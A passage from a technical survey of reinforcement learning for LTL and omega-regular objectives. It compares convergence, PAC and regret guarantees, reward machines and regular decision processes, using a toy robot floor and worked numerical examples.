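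*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for every omega-regular objective and that the machine needs memory in general. A floor with two wings illustrates both results. In the east wing, the robot falls down the stairs on arrival with probability 1 − x, and otherwise patrols past the dock forever. In the west wing, each patrol passes through a door that opens with probability q at each push, and q may be 0.

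Suppose the rewards have no memory. If q = 0, the west wing is worthless, so the east wing must have a higher average reward for every positive x, however small. The reward for a failed push in the west therefore can't exceed the reward for a step at the bottom of the stairs, and must be less than the average reward per step of a successful patrol in the east. But if q is tiny and positive, a robot in the west spends nearly all its time on failed pushes. The east then has the higher average reward when x = 0.9, although the west satisfies G F dock with probability 1.

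One bit of memory solves this. The machine records whether the west door has ever opened. In the west, it gives a reward of 1 for each step after the door first opens and 0 for each step before. In the east, it gives 1 for each step of the patrol and 0 for each step on the stairs. The average reward in the west is now 1 if q is positive and 0 if q = 0, and in the east it is x, so the average reward equals the satisfaction probability for all values of x and q. The steps without reward before the door first opens don't affect the long-run average, though they would matter under discounting.

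Le and colleagues also give what they describe as the first proof that an average-reward learning algorithm converges in environments where a run may end up in any of several inescapable sets of states. Their translation generally produces such environments. A learner can therefore converge in the limit for every LTL formula, which Alur and colleagues had also listed as an open problem.

According to Palasamudram and colleagues, the algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. In a finite environment, a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 is also optimal for the average, so the discount factors eventually pass the unknown threshold. If stage k used γ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ on the toy floor, the long route would be better from stage 14 onwards for p = 0.001 and from stage 24 onwards for p = 10⁻⁶.

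Le and colleagues didn't implement the algorithm. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also applies average reward to continuing tasks, specified by good-for-MDP Büchi automata.

### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues use neither rewards nor discount factors. Their algorithm learns a model for reachability goals in stages. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is at least 2⁻ᵏ and sets both the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ to 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates runs, sometimes taking random actions to keep exploring. It then collapses the end components it has found and computes the best policy in the resulting model.

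With probability 1, the policies eventually become exactly optimal. Once 2⁻ᵏ is below the true p_min, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Because there are only finitely many positional policies, a positive gap separates the best value from the next best. Once 2⁻ᵏ is below this gap too, every ε-optimal policy is optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

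On the toy floor with p = 10⁻⁶, the two routes have values 0.9 and 1 for F dock. Stage 4 is enough for the gap of 0.1, but p_min requires stage 20. The probability that any stage from stage 20 onwards outputs the wrong route is at most 2⁻¹⁹, about two in a million.

Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap from below for environments with rational probabilities in which every policy eventually ends the run. Each policy's value is then a fraction with a bounded denominator, and two different fractions of this kind can't be arbitrarily close. If D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any state and action, the gap is at least

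(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|).

For the original toy floor, where D = 10, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the true gap is 0.1. The bound would put the first reliable stage at 58 instead of 4. Using it also requires knowing D, and an owner who doesn't know the probabilities is unlikely to know D.

They describe their guarantee as significantly stronger than that of Le and colleagues, which concerns only the convergence of values. The difference is small for positional policies because there are finitely many of them, so values that converge to the optimum must eventually equal it. The real gain is that we can use p_min and the gap to explain when this happens, whereas a threshold for the discount factor gives little information about the environment.

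The proof requires too many simulations to be practical. Suppose the learner were given the fact that six steps are enough on the original toy floor to come within 1/64 of the long route's value, and took random actions with probability 0.1. The formulas in the proof would still require roughly 10²⁸ runs in stage 4. Without that fact, the learner would have to derive a safe number of steps from |S| and the current guess for p_min, which would make the number of runs far larger.

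### Converging without knowing it

A *stopping time* is a moment that a learner can recognise from the data collected so far. The moment after which all the learner's policies are optimal is not a stopping time, because it also depends on what the learner hasn't seen.

In the toy floor example with p = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm treats the long route's door as locked in stage k only after enough failed pushes to rule out that a push opens it with probability 2⁻ᵏ or more. The table shows how many pushes this takes if a third of δ is allotted to wrongly ruling that out, and how likely the door is to stay shut throughout.

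| Stage | Failed pushes required | Chance that the door has never opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 309 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 98% |
| 15 | 776,000 | 46% |
| 20 | 32 million | practically 0 |

If the robot pushes no more often than this, the learner most likely recommends the short route wrongly for ten stages in a row, with a value near 0.9 and rising confidence. On a floor where the door really is locked, the learner would collect the same data and correctly make the same recommendation. A long period without change therefore does not prove convergence.

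The program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested stops heuristically, when a further stage no longer narrows the interval between the upper and lower bounds by more than a chosen amount. They had to add a minimum number of stages, because in some experiments the interval began to shrink only after many samples. The program also replaces the theoretical number of runs with one that grows with k² and the number of discovered states.

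They ran it ten times on each of nine benchmark models. The median stage at which the policy settled was 2, and the learned policies' values were within 0.01 of the known optimum on every model. Five of the nine show how much the effort varied:

| Model | States | Optimal value | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
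| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The Zeroconf result is uninformative because every policy is optimal when the optimum is 0. The other results suggest that good policies can appear long before the theory guarantees them. In stage 2, the algorithm still assumes that no possible transition has a probability below ¼. On the dining philosophers model, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds on its value only began to converge around stage 16. The researchers could recognise the early success because they knew the optimal value. An owner without that knowledge would have had no evidence at stage 2 that the policy was optimal, and would have had to wait at least until the bounds converged.

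### From reachability to all of LTL

Palasamudram and colleagues claim that their result immediately extends to every LTL formula. They argue that the graph alone determines the product states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, so the only remaining problem is reaching those states.

But their algorithm takes the target set as an input, and a learner that doesn't know the graph doesn't know this set, so the extension needs a further argument. The learner can recompute the target set in each stage from the transitions it has seen. If it keeps trying every action in every reachable state, every possible transition eventually appears with probability 1. There are finitely many transitions, so from some stage onwards the learner's graph is complete and its target set is correct. The proof for reachability then applies to the remaining stages.

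The learner could instead use the target state from Hahn and colleagues' 2018 scheme, since it knows that state from the start. But it would have to raise ζ from stage to stage to pass the unknown threshold, which adds transitions with ever smaller probabilities. If 1 − ζ shrank as fast as 2⁻ᵏ, the guess for p_min might never become small enough for the modified environment. A slower schedule, such as 1 − ζ = 2^(−k/2), would avoid this.

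With either repair, the learner converges for G F dock as it does for F dock, but its early mistakes can be much worse, as they are when an owner sets p_min too high. The learner can recommend the short route for many stages until it sees a rare fall there, even though that route's true satisfaction probability is 0.

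## Regret bounds for temporal logic objectives

A learner that converges in the limit may recommend the wrong route for ten stages in a row, and its guarantee puts no limit on how much that costs. Regret measures this cost. If the learner uses policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)).

An algorithm is *regret-free* if its average regret R(K)/K tends to 0. Regret depends on the policies the learner chooses, not on how the episodes turn out, because V(π_k) is the probability that π_k would satisfy the formula if the run continued forever. On the toy floor, each episode with the short-route policy adds 0.1 to the regret for F dock and 1 to the regret for G F dock, even if the robot doesn't fall in that episode.

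The definition needs episodes that reset, because the robot can fall into a trap. On a two-door floor, a robot without resets has only one choice that matters. On at least one of the two floors, it ends up on the stairs with probability ½ or more, and nothing it learns afterwards can make up for that. With resets, a fall spoils only part of one episode.

### Why existing regret algorithms don't carry over

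Regret algorithms for average reward usually don't use resets. The best-known, UCRL2, assumes that the environment is *communicating*, meaning the robot can get from every state to every other. The reward lost to a mistake is then limited by the time it takes to get back. UCRL2's regret bound grows with the *diameter*, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect, and a trap makes the diameter infinite.

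The stairs make the toy floor non-communicating, but the product MDP can have traps even when the floor has none. If the task is to enter the kitchen exactly once, the robot can always travel between the corridor, the kitchen and the dock, but after it enters the kitchen a second time, the automaton stays in "too often" forever.

Another group of algorithms minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. They assume that every step has a positive cost and that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. If the toy floor's long route is locked, the robot can reach the dock with probability at most 0.9, so every policy has infinite expected cost. A large finite penalty for falling avoids this, but the regret then measures cost instead of satisfaction probability.

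In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani present what they describe as the first regret-free algorithm for LTL. The algorithm first appeared in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024).

### The algorithm for reach-avoid tasks

The core of the method handles *reach-avoid* tasks such as (¬stairs) U dock, where the robot must reach a goal set G without first entering a bad set B. For now, suppose that the learner knows the graph. It can then add to B every state from which the goal is out of reach. Each episode k has four steps:

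1. For every state-action pair, work out which next-state distributions are still plausible. If the learner has sampled the pair N times, these are the distributions whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most β = √(8|S| ln(2|A|k/δ)/N).
2. Among all plausible models, find the model and the policy with the highest probability of reaching G.
3. Set a deadline H_k, the smallest number of steps after which the robot would have reached G with probability at least 1 − 1/√k in that model, counting a return to the start after each visit to B.
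4. Follow the policy until the robot reaches G or the deadline passes. If the robot enters B, put it back at the start and continue.

Suppose the robot has reached the dock on 90% of its trips along the short route, and β is 0.1. The optimistic model moves half of β from the stairs to the dock, which raises the chance of success to 0.95. The intervals narrow slowly. At episode 100 with δ = 0.1, a pair on the toy floor needs about 50 samples before its interval excludes anything, and about 20,000 before β falls to 0.1.

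The deadline lets the learner abandon a run that may never end, and it grows slowly enough to keep episodes short. If the correct door on a two-door floor opens with probability 0.01, an accurate model gives a deadline of about 230 steps in episode 100 and 690 in episode one million. Early deadlines are shorter than an accurate model would give because the optimistic model overestimates the probability that the door opens.

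The proof separates *slow* episodes, in which the deadline passes, from *fast* ones, in which the robot reaches G in time. A slow episode adds at most 1 to the regret. In the optimistic model, episode k is slow with probability at most 1/√k, and these probabilities sum to at most 2√K. The robot can have more slow episodes on the real floor than the model predicts, but only because of errors in the model.

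In fast episodes, too, the regret comes from errors in the model. The optimistic model's value is at least V*, up to a small numerical error, so a policy can fall short only if the model is wrong about transitions that the policy uses. Using them provides samples, and after N samples the error is of order 1/√N. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, the errors add up to the square root of the total number of steps. If no deadline exceeds α steps, the regret from both kinds of episode is of the order of

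|S| √(|A| α K),

up to logarithmic factors. The average regret therefore shrinks like 1/√K.

### From reach-avoid to all of LTL

For a general formula, Majumdar and colleagues build the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton. G becomes the union of the accepting end components, and B contains the states from which the robot can't reach any of them. The learner minimises regret for reaching G from the initial state.

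The published definition of a maximal end component is too narrow for the reduction because it requires that no policy can leave the component. On the toy floor, it would exclude the hall and the dock because the robot can leave them by the short route, but G F dock depends on them. The reduction works with the usual definition, which only requires that the robot can choose to stay in the component.

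The learner needs the graph to find G and B, and learns it in a separate phase using a lower bound on p_min. For each state, it finds a policy that can reach the state from the start. It then follows that policy repeatedly until it has tried every action in that state often enough to rule out unseen transitions. The owner can reuse the graph for other formulas on the same floor.

### Where p_min enters

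Both parts of the method depend on p_min. In the regret bound, it enters through the deadlines. The paper bounds the longest deadline by about 3Λ ln(2√K), where

Λ = |S| ln δ / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

is an upper limit on the expected time to reach G, with a return to the start after each visit to B. The planner also uses Λ to reject policies that would take too long. On the two-door floor with p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, Λ is about 7 million steps, although a robot that pushes the correct door needs only 100 on average.

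Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee puts average regret on that floor below 0.05 after about 700,000 episodes if α is 100, but only after 5 × 10¹⁰ if α is 7 million. With the constants included, and with deadlines based on the true door probability, the figure is about 2 × 10¹¹ episodes.

Learning the graph takes far more steps. The bound for Majumdar and colleagues' graph learner is proportional to 1/p_min^(4|S|), up to other factors, so it is exponential in the number of states, although they call the learner polynomial. For the same three-state floor, it comes to about 10³¹ steps. The row of ten doors shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable when the learner can only start runs from the initial state. The regret bound excludes this phase. Including it would add a fixed amount to R(K), which wouldn't change the √K growth but could dominate the total for any realistic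 K.

If the declared p_min is too high, the regret can grow in proportion to K without the learner detecting a problem. For G F dock, a learner that has missed a rare fall on the short route treats that route as a safe way to stay inside an accepting end component. The robot starts in that component, so every episode immediately counts as a success. Each episode with a short-route policy adds 1 to the regret, but the robot never patrols long enough to observe the fall.

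### The gridworld comparison

Majumdar and colleagues tested the reach-avoid algorithm on square grids surrounded by walls. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, and a robot that hits a wall stays there. They ran the algorithm ten times with δ = 0.1 on a 6 × 6 grid, which has 4 actions and 17 states after merging the walls. The average regret over these runs fell quickly, and the learner found an optimal policy within the first few episodes.

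On a 4 × 4 grid with 5 states, the researchers' algorithm reduced average regret much faster than ω-PAC, the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. The researchers attribute this to updating the policy after every episode, whereas ω-PAC waits until it has enough samples. However, their algorithm started with the correct graph, which ω-PAC has to discover. The grids are also easy in that a failed move does no harm. Every positional policy therefore succeeds with probability 0 or 1, and average regret is the fraction of episodes that used a policy that never succeeds.

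They also compared how many episodes each theory requires to bring average regret (for ω-PAC, the fraction of bad episodes) to at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. The grids ranged from 4 × 4, with 5 states, to 16 × 16, with 197. They gave ω-PAC a recurrence time equal to the number of states, and set p_min to 0.01, although the smallest probability in these grids is 0.1. The regret algorithm needed fewer episodes, especially on the larger grids.

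This result can't be based on the deadlines that p_min guarantees, because with 197 states and p_min = 0.01, Λ is above 10³⁹⁶, while ω-PAC's bound is only polynomial in 197. The 2024 version gives the optimal policy's average time to the goal as 27 steps for the largest grid. If the comparison used times of that size, it shows how well the regret algorithm does when episodes are short, but not what someone who knows only p_min can guarantee.

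### Is low regret weaker than convergence?

Palasamudram and colleagues call regret-free guarantees "significantly weaker" than convergence in the limit, because a regret-free learner may output infinitely many suboptimal policies. Majumdar and colleagues object that asymptotic guarantees give no information about performance during learning, whereas their own guarantee gives bounds after finitely many episodes. The table uses four sequences of policies to show what each guarantee allows. Its last column is a PAC guarantee in the sense of Alur and colleagues, which here allows at most 1,000 policies that are more than 0.05 below the optimum.

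| Shortfall V* − V(π_k) | Converges | R(K)/K → 0 | R(K) ≤ √K for every K | At most 1,000 bad policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if k is 1, 4, 9, 16, …; otherwise 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 for the first million episodes, then 0 | Yes | Yes | No, fails from K = 2 until K = 10¹² | No |
| 0.04 in every episode | No | No | No, fails after K = 625 | Yes |
| 1/(2√k) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 99 |

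Every sequence that converges also has vanishing average regret, but the first row shows that the converse is false. Palasamudram and colleagues are therefore right about the definition of "regret-free". However, an explicit bound on R(K) is stronger than the definition requires, and it rules out the second sequence, which convergence allows.

This algorithm could realistically choose bad policies infinitely often. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) studied regret for rewards over a fixed horizon and observed that a learner tries every action in every state infinitely often if its confidence intervals contain the logarithm of the number of episodes. The β of Majumdar and colleagues contains ln k, so the interval for an action widens again while the robot isn't using it. Suppose a three-state floor has two routes to the dock, with success probabilities of 0.9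 and 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the learner never stops taking the worse route, but does so very rarely in later episodes, with roughly 9,000 times in the first million episodes and 19,000 in the first trillion.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than K in every environment and limit in advance the number of bad policies it uses. A learner that permanently abandons an action after a fixed number of tries may abandon the best one, and even a small chance of this makes expected regret grow in proportion to K.

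Bounds that hold only with high probability can avoid this conflict. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm *Uniform-PAC* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε for all ε at once. The last sequence in the table meets this condition, since it has at most 1/(4ε²) such episodes. If the polynomial is of order 1/ε², the guarantee implies convergence with probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC guarantee for every ε, and regret of order √K. An ordinary PAC guarantee of order 1/ε² gives only regret of order K^(2/3), and it requires choosing ε = K^(−1/3) in advance. Their algorithm UBEV is Uniform-PAC for any known horizon, so it can handle finitary formulas when run on the product. For F dock, no Uniform-PAC bound can be independent of the transition probabilities, because it would also be a PAC bound, and no PAC bound of that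 kind exists.

### From low regret to one good policy

An owner eventually wants to stop learning and keep one policy. The latest policy is a poor choice, because a regret bound does not guarantee that the policy from any particular episode is good. In the first sequence of the table, the policy from episode 10,000 is useless, although the average regret is only 0.01.

The owner can instead draw one of the K policies at random, with equal probabilities, and follow it from then on. The draw and the policy together form a randomised policy whose satisfaction probability is the average of V(π₁), …, V(π_K), which is exactly

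V* − R(K)/K.

If R(K) ≤ C√K with probability at least 1 − δ, then K = C²/ε² episodes are enough to make this randomised policy ε-optimal with the same probability. The guarantee is an average over the draw, so the owner in the example still has a 1% chance of drawing a useless policy. In general, the chance of drawing a policy with a shortfall of at least η is at most R(K)/(Kη). An owner who wants a single reliable policy therefore needs a smaller average regret, which takes more episodes.

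The owner can't observe R(K) because it depends on the unknown values, so the owner must choose K from the bound. If C depended only on δ and the numbers of states and actions, the random draw would be a PAC algorithm for F dock, but the two-door floors rule out such an algorithm. Any explicit √K bound for this task must therefore depend on p_min, a settling time or some other property of the environment. Without knowing such a property, a learner can still make average regret tend to 0, for example by guessing p_min in stages, but the owner can't calculate when it will be small enough.

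## Sample bounds for reward machines

The regret algorithm for temporal logic needs p_min because its task has no deadline and no discount. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that reads the labels of a run and gives a reward at each step, depending on its own state and the label. Its state holds the task's memory, and the designer sets the time scale separately by choosing whether to discount the rewards, add them up over a fixed number of steps, or average them over an infinite run.

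One example is a robot that has to visit the four corners of a building repeatedly in a fixed order. The reward machine has four states, which record the corner that comes next, and gives a reward of 1 at the end of each round. The robot can decide where to go from its position and the machine's state together, but not from its position alone.

If the learner knows the reward machine, the product of machine and environment is an ordinary MDP whose size the learner also knows. With discounted rewards or fixed-length episodes, existing PAC algorithms work on this product, and their sample bounds don't depend on the transition probabilities. The product has far fewer states than the construction of Yang and colleagues, which treats every history as a state. A learner can save even more samples by using the part of the product it already knows.

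### One sample for ten pairs

Suppose the environment has 100 states and 4 actions, and the reward machine has 10 states. The product then has 1,000 states and 4,000 state-action pairs. But the environment's next state doesn't depend on the machine, and the machine's current state and the label determine its next state, so the learner has to estimate only 400 distributions, one for each state-action pair of the environment. Each sample therefore applies to ten state-action pairs of the product. For example, what a robot learns by trying a door before it collects a parcel still applies after it has collected the parcel.

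The saving can be calculated for a learner with a generative model. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, and rewards scaled so that a run's discounted total lies between 0 and 1, the earlier bound for discounted reward allows an error η of about 0.0056 in each distribution. Estimating a distribution over m possible next states this accurately takes about m/η² samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

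| What the learner treats as unknown | Distributions | Next states considered | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment only | 400 | 100 | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Every pair of the product, with the machine's next state known | 4,000 | 100 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Every pair of the product, with nothing known about the machine | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

The reward machine adds no error, since a model that is accurate for the environment is equally accurate for the product of the environment and the machine. A learner that ignores the machine's structure has to consider more distributions and more next states.

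### Regret for average reward

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, used this sharing for long-run average reward. Their robot learns during a single run of T steps, with no resets. If g* is the best possible average reward and r_t is the reward at step t, the regret is

R(T) = T g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

The algorithm, UCRL-RM, adapts UCRL2 to a known deterministic reward machine. Like the regret algorithm for reach-avoid tasks, it follows the best policy in the most optimistic plausible model. It counts samples for each state-action pair of the environment, regardless of the machine's state, so in the worked case ten machine states contribute to each count. It keeps the same policy until one of these counts has doubled.

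The regret bound also depends on travel times. Let D be the diameter of the product. For a product state (q, s), let D(q, s) be the diameter restricted to the machine states that can follow q in one step from s. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the regret for every T ≥ 2 is of the order of

√( c |A| T (|S| + ln(√T/δ)) ) + D √( T ln(√T/δ) ),

where c is the sum, over all environment states s, of the largest D(q, s)² for any q. The restricted travel times are enough in the first term because an error about the environment's next state can send the run only to a product state that is one step away. The resulting loss is at most about the time needed to get from there to where the robot should have been.

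D(q, s) can be much smaller than D. Suppose that at each step the robot reaches a control panel with probability 0.1, and each visit turns a dial with 100 positions by one notch in either direction. Turning the dial to the opposite position takes about 500 steps, so D is about 500. But one step moves the dial by at most one notch, so every D(q, s) is at most about 21.

If every D(q, s) is as large as D, the bound in the worked case is about 200 D√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 2,000 D√T for UCRL2 on the plain product. With D = 200, bringing the average regret per step below 0.05 would take 6.4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 6.4 × 10¹³. In general, the improvement in regret is at least a factor of |Q|, the number of machine states, as long as ln T is small compared with |S|. For much larger T the factor falls to √|Q|, but with 100 environment states T would have to exceed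 10⁴³ steps.

A second version of the algorithm uses tighter confidence intervals, which replace one factor of |S| with the number of possible next states. In a grid world with four possible next states per action, the 200 becomes 40.

Bourel and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

√( D |S| |A| T ).

The lower bound holds even for a learner that knows the machine and its rewards. It doesn't contain |Q|, but its proof requires D to be at least |Q|(6 + 2 log |S|), with the logarithm to base |A|, which is 126 in the worked case. A larger machine can still raise the regret by making the robot travel further between product states. The researchers call their algorithms near-optimal, which is fair for the dependence on T and |A|, but a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds in the other quantities. With D = 200, the lower bound allows an average regret of 0.05 after about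 3 × 10⁷ steps, 20,000 times fewer than the number given by the upper bound for the first version.

The researchers ran both versions on three patrolling tasks, for between 100,000 and a million steps, and compared them with three general algorithms on the plain product. Both versions had much lower regret than the general algorithms in every task. In the grid worlds, the version with the looser intervals did better, even though its regret bound is weaker. This may be partly because they cut the planning step short to save computing time.

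Like UCRL2, these algorithms assume that the product is communicating, which excludes the toy floor. The product may not be communicating even when the environment and the machine each are. For example, if a robot alternates between two rooms and the machine alternates between two states, two of the four combinations never occur.

### Machines with random transitions

A *probabilistic reward machine* represents events with uncertain outcomes as random transitions between its own states. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to start a washing machine. The robot succeeds with probability 0.95 if it has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't.

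The 2024 algorithm, UCRL-PRM, can see the machine's state but has to estimate its transition probabilities as well as the environment's. A transition in the product then has a probability that is the product of two unknown numbers. Finding the best plausible model exactly would be NP-hard in general, so the algorithm searches a slightly larger set of models, for which linear programs are enough. Let E be the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state. The regret is of the order of

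D √( (|S|²|A| + |Q|²E) T ).

The bound now adds the machine's size to the environment's instead of multiplying the two. In the worked case with E = 5, the learner must estimate 50 extra distributions, each over only 10 machine states, and the coefficient of D√T rises from 200 to 201. The main drawback is that this bound uses the full diameter D instead of the restricted diameters.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, studied a setting with resets. Each episode lasts H steps, and the learner knows the random machine but not the environment. For instance, a warehouse robot may know that an item isn't ready 20% of the time. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. To compute the bonus, it first averages over the machine's next state, which it can do exactly, so that the only uncertainty left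 is about the environment. Over T steps in total, the regret is of the order of

√( H |S| |A| T ) + H² |S|² |A|^(3/2) + H √T.

The first term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it dominates only after a very large number of steps. Lin and Zhang's condition for this is T ≥ H³|S|³|A|², which is 2 × 10¹² steps in the worked case with H = 50. With the constants in their theorem and a 10% chance of failure, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about 10¹⁵ steps.

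The table gives the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, and the worked case in brackets.

| | Machine | With sharing | Plain product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourel and colleagues, 2023 | Deterministic, known | D\|S\|√(\|A\|T) at worst (200 D√T) | D\|S\|\|Q\|√(\|A\|T) (2,000 D√T) |
| Bourel and colleagues, 2024 | Random, probabilities unknown | D√((\|S\|²\|A\| + \|Q\|²E)T) (201 D√T) | D\|S\|\|Q\|√(\|A\|T) (2,000 D√T) |
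| Lin and Zhang | Random, known | √(H\|S\|\|A\|T) (20 √(HT)) | √(H\|S\|\|Q\|\|A\|T) (63 √(HT)) |

The last entry in the table is a lower bound for arbitrary MDPs with |S||Q| states. Bourel and colleagues point out for average reward that the MDPs used to prove such bounds are not products of an environment and a machine. Lin and Zhang's claim that a general algorithm on the product can't do better than this entry is therefore too strong. The table compares guarantees, and a general algorithm might do better on a product than its guarantee.

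Lin and Zhang also show that a learner can explore before it knows the task. With high probability, about

|S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε²

episodes are enough to find a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward, where G is the largest total reward of an episode. (A second term is smaller for small ε, and a planner still has to find the policy.) A finitary LTL formula is a reward of this kind with G = 1, so a single round of exploration would serve every formula that H steps can decide. In the worked case with H = 50 and ε = 0.05, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. A generative model does the same with about 4 × 10¹⁰ samples.

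*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same separation when the learner must also discover the reward structure. Its algorithm, QR-Max, learns the environment and the reward machine separately, and a variant, QR-MaxRM, is given the machine. In experiments on an office grid, combining the separation with a known machine reduced the number of samples by a factor of 100 or more compared with the best published alternatives.

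The paper's theoretical comparison is less convincing. For a grid with 225 states, it gives a sample bound of 2,700 for QR-Max and 3.5 × 10¹² for a general algorithm. Both figures leave out ε. The first also leaves out the discount factor, while the second includes the cube of a 250-step horizon. The second is also miscalculated, since 225 × 4 × 250³ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰.

### When the memory is unknown

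So far, the history has affected only the reward. It can also affect what happens next, as when a car skids more easily because it rained earlier. In a *regular decision process*, the next observation and reward depend on the history through a finite automaton that the learner can't see. The learner has to work out what to remember from its observations.

The standard example is the T-maze. A robot sees a sign, walks down a corridor and turns left or right at the end. Only the sign shows where the goal is. The corridor looks the same whether the goal is left or right, so the robot has to remember one bit.

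Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, gave the first algorithm for discounted rewards with a polynomial bound. It collects episodes of random actions and treats two histories as the same memory state if their continuations look alike. It then solves the resulting MDP. The bound depends on the number n of memory states and on three further properties:

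- The *degree of determinism* η is the smallest nonzero probability of any next observation. This is p_min, applied to observations.
- The *reachability* ρ is the smallest nonzero probability that random actions lead to a given memory state within n steps.
- The *distinguishability* μ measures how different two memory states look. For any two of them, some continuation differs in probability by at least μ under random actions.

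If the learner knows n, the expected number of steps is of the order of

|A| n |Σ| / (ρη) × ( 1/μ² + n²|Σ|²|A|²r² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) ),

up to logarithmic factors, where r is the largest reward and |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward.

In the paper's running example, a robot crosses a grid with two rows and has to avoid one enemy in each column. Suppose there are ten columns, and each enemy is in the top row with probability 0.9 or 0.1. These probabilities swap whenever the robot hits an enemy, so the robot has to remember which one currently applies. Here n = 20, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and μ = 0.05. With γ = 0.9, a perfect score would be 10, and for ε = 0.5 the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps. Almost all of this comes from the second term. The first would matter only if μ were as small as 3 × 10⁻⁷.

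Such small values occur in the T-maze. If the corridor takes ten moves and the robot chooses among four directions at random, the shortest continuation that reveals what the sign means has probability 4⁻¹¹, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) uses the T-maze to show that μ can shrink exponentially as the number of memory states grows.

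### Rare evidence about memory

Like p_min, distinguishability and reachability matter because they measure how rarely the learner sees evidence it needs. If p_min is small, the learner can miss a possible transition. If ρ is small, it can miss a memory state, and if μ is small, it can miss the difference between two memory states. For example, if the learner has a million random episodes of 11 moves in the T-maze, there is a 62% chance that none of them goes straight to the end and turns. The learner would then have no evidence that the sign matters, and its policy would reach the goal only half the time.

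An owner doesn't usually know these properties. Ronca and De Giacomo's main algorithm doesn't require them or n as inputs. It tries increasingly large values of n and keeps returning new policies. Their theorem bounds the number of steps after which every new policy is near-optimal with the required confidence, but the bound depends on ρ, μ and η, so the owner can't calculate it. This guarantee is weaker than the PAC definition for LTL, which allows no such quantities in the bound.

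Unlike p_min, the three properties determine whether learning is efficient, not whether it is possible. For F dock, no finite sample bound exists without p_min or a substitute. With discounted rewards or a fixed horizon H, a bound exists that contains none of the three properties, because the learner can treat every history of up to H steps as a state. In the T-maze, this means trying about four million sequences of moves a few times each. In general this approach is infeasible, because even 100 observations, 4 actions and ten steps give about 10²⁶ histories.

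Ronca and De Giacomo prove that no polynomial bound can omit any of their parameters if a standard problem in cryptography is hard. In that problem, the learner sees random strings of bits. For each string, it is told whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the answers are wrong. A modest number of strings contains enough information to identify the subset, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The argument for μ therefore concerns computing time, which their definition counts along with the robot's actions. The lower bound for the two-door floors holds however much computing power the learner has.

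### Learning from recorded data

An *offline* learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't explore. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) introduced RegORL, the first algorithm with a sample bound for this setting. RegORL learns the automaton from the data, adds the automaton's state to each record, and passes the result to any offline algorithm for ordinary MDPs.

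In one example, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms. A robot sees only the room it is in, so it has to remember which of four situations it is in: the button hasn't been pressed, the cookie could be in either room, the cookie must be in the first room, or the cookie must be in the second.

The bound depends in two ways on the policy that produced the data. That policy has to visit the situations that matter for the best policy often enough, a requirement that takes the place of reachability. It also has to make the memory states distinguishable. If nobody pressed the button while the data were recorded, no algorithm could learn what it does.

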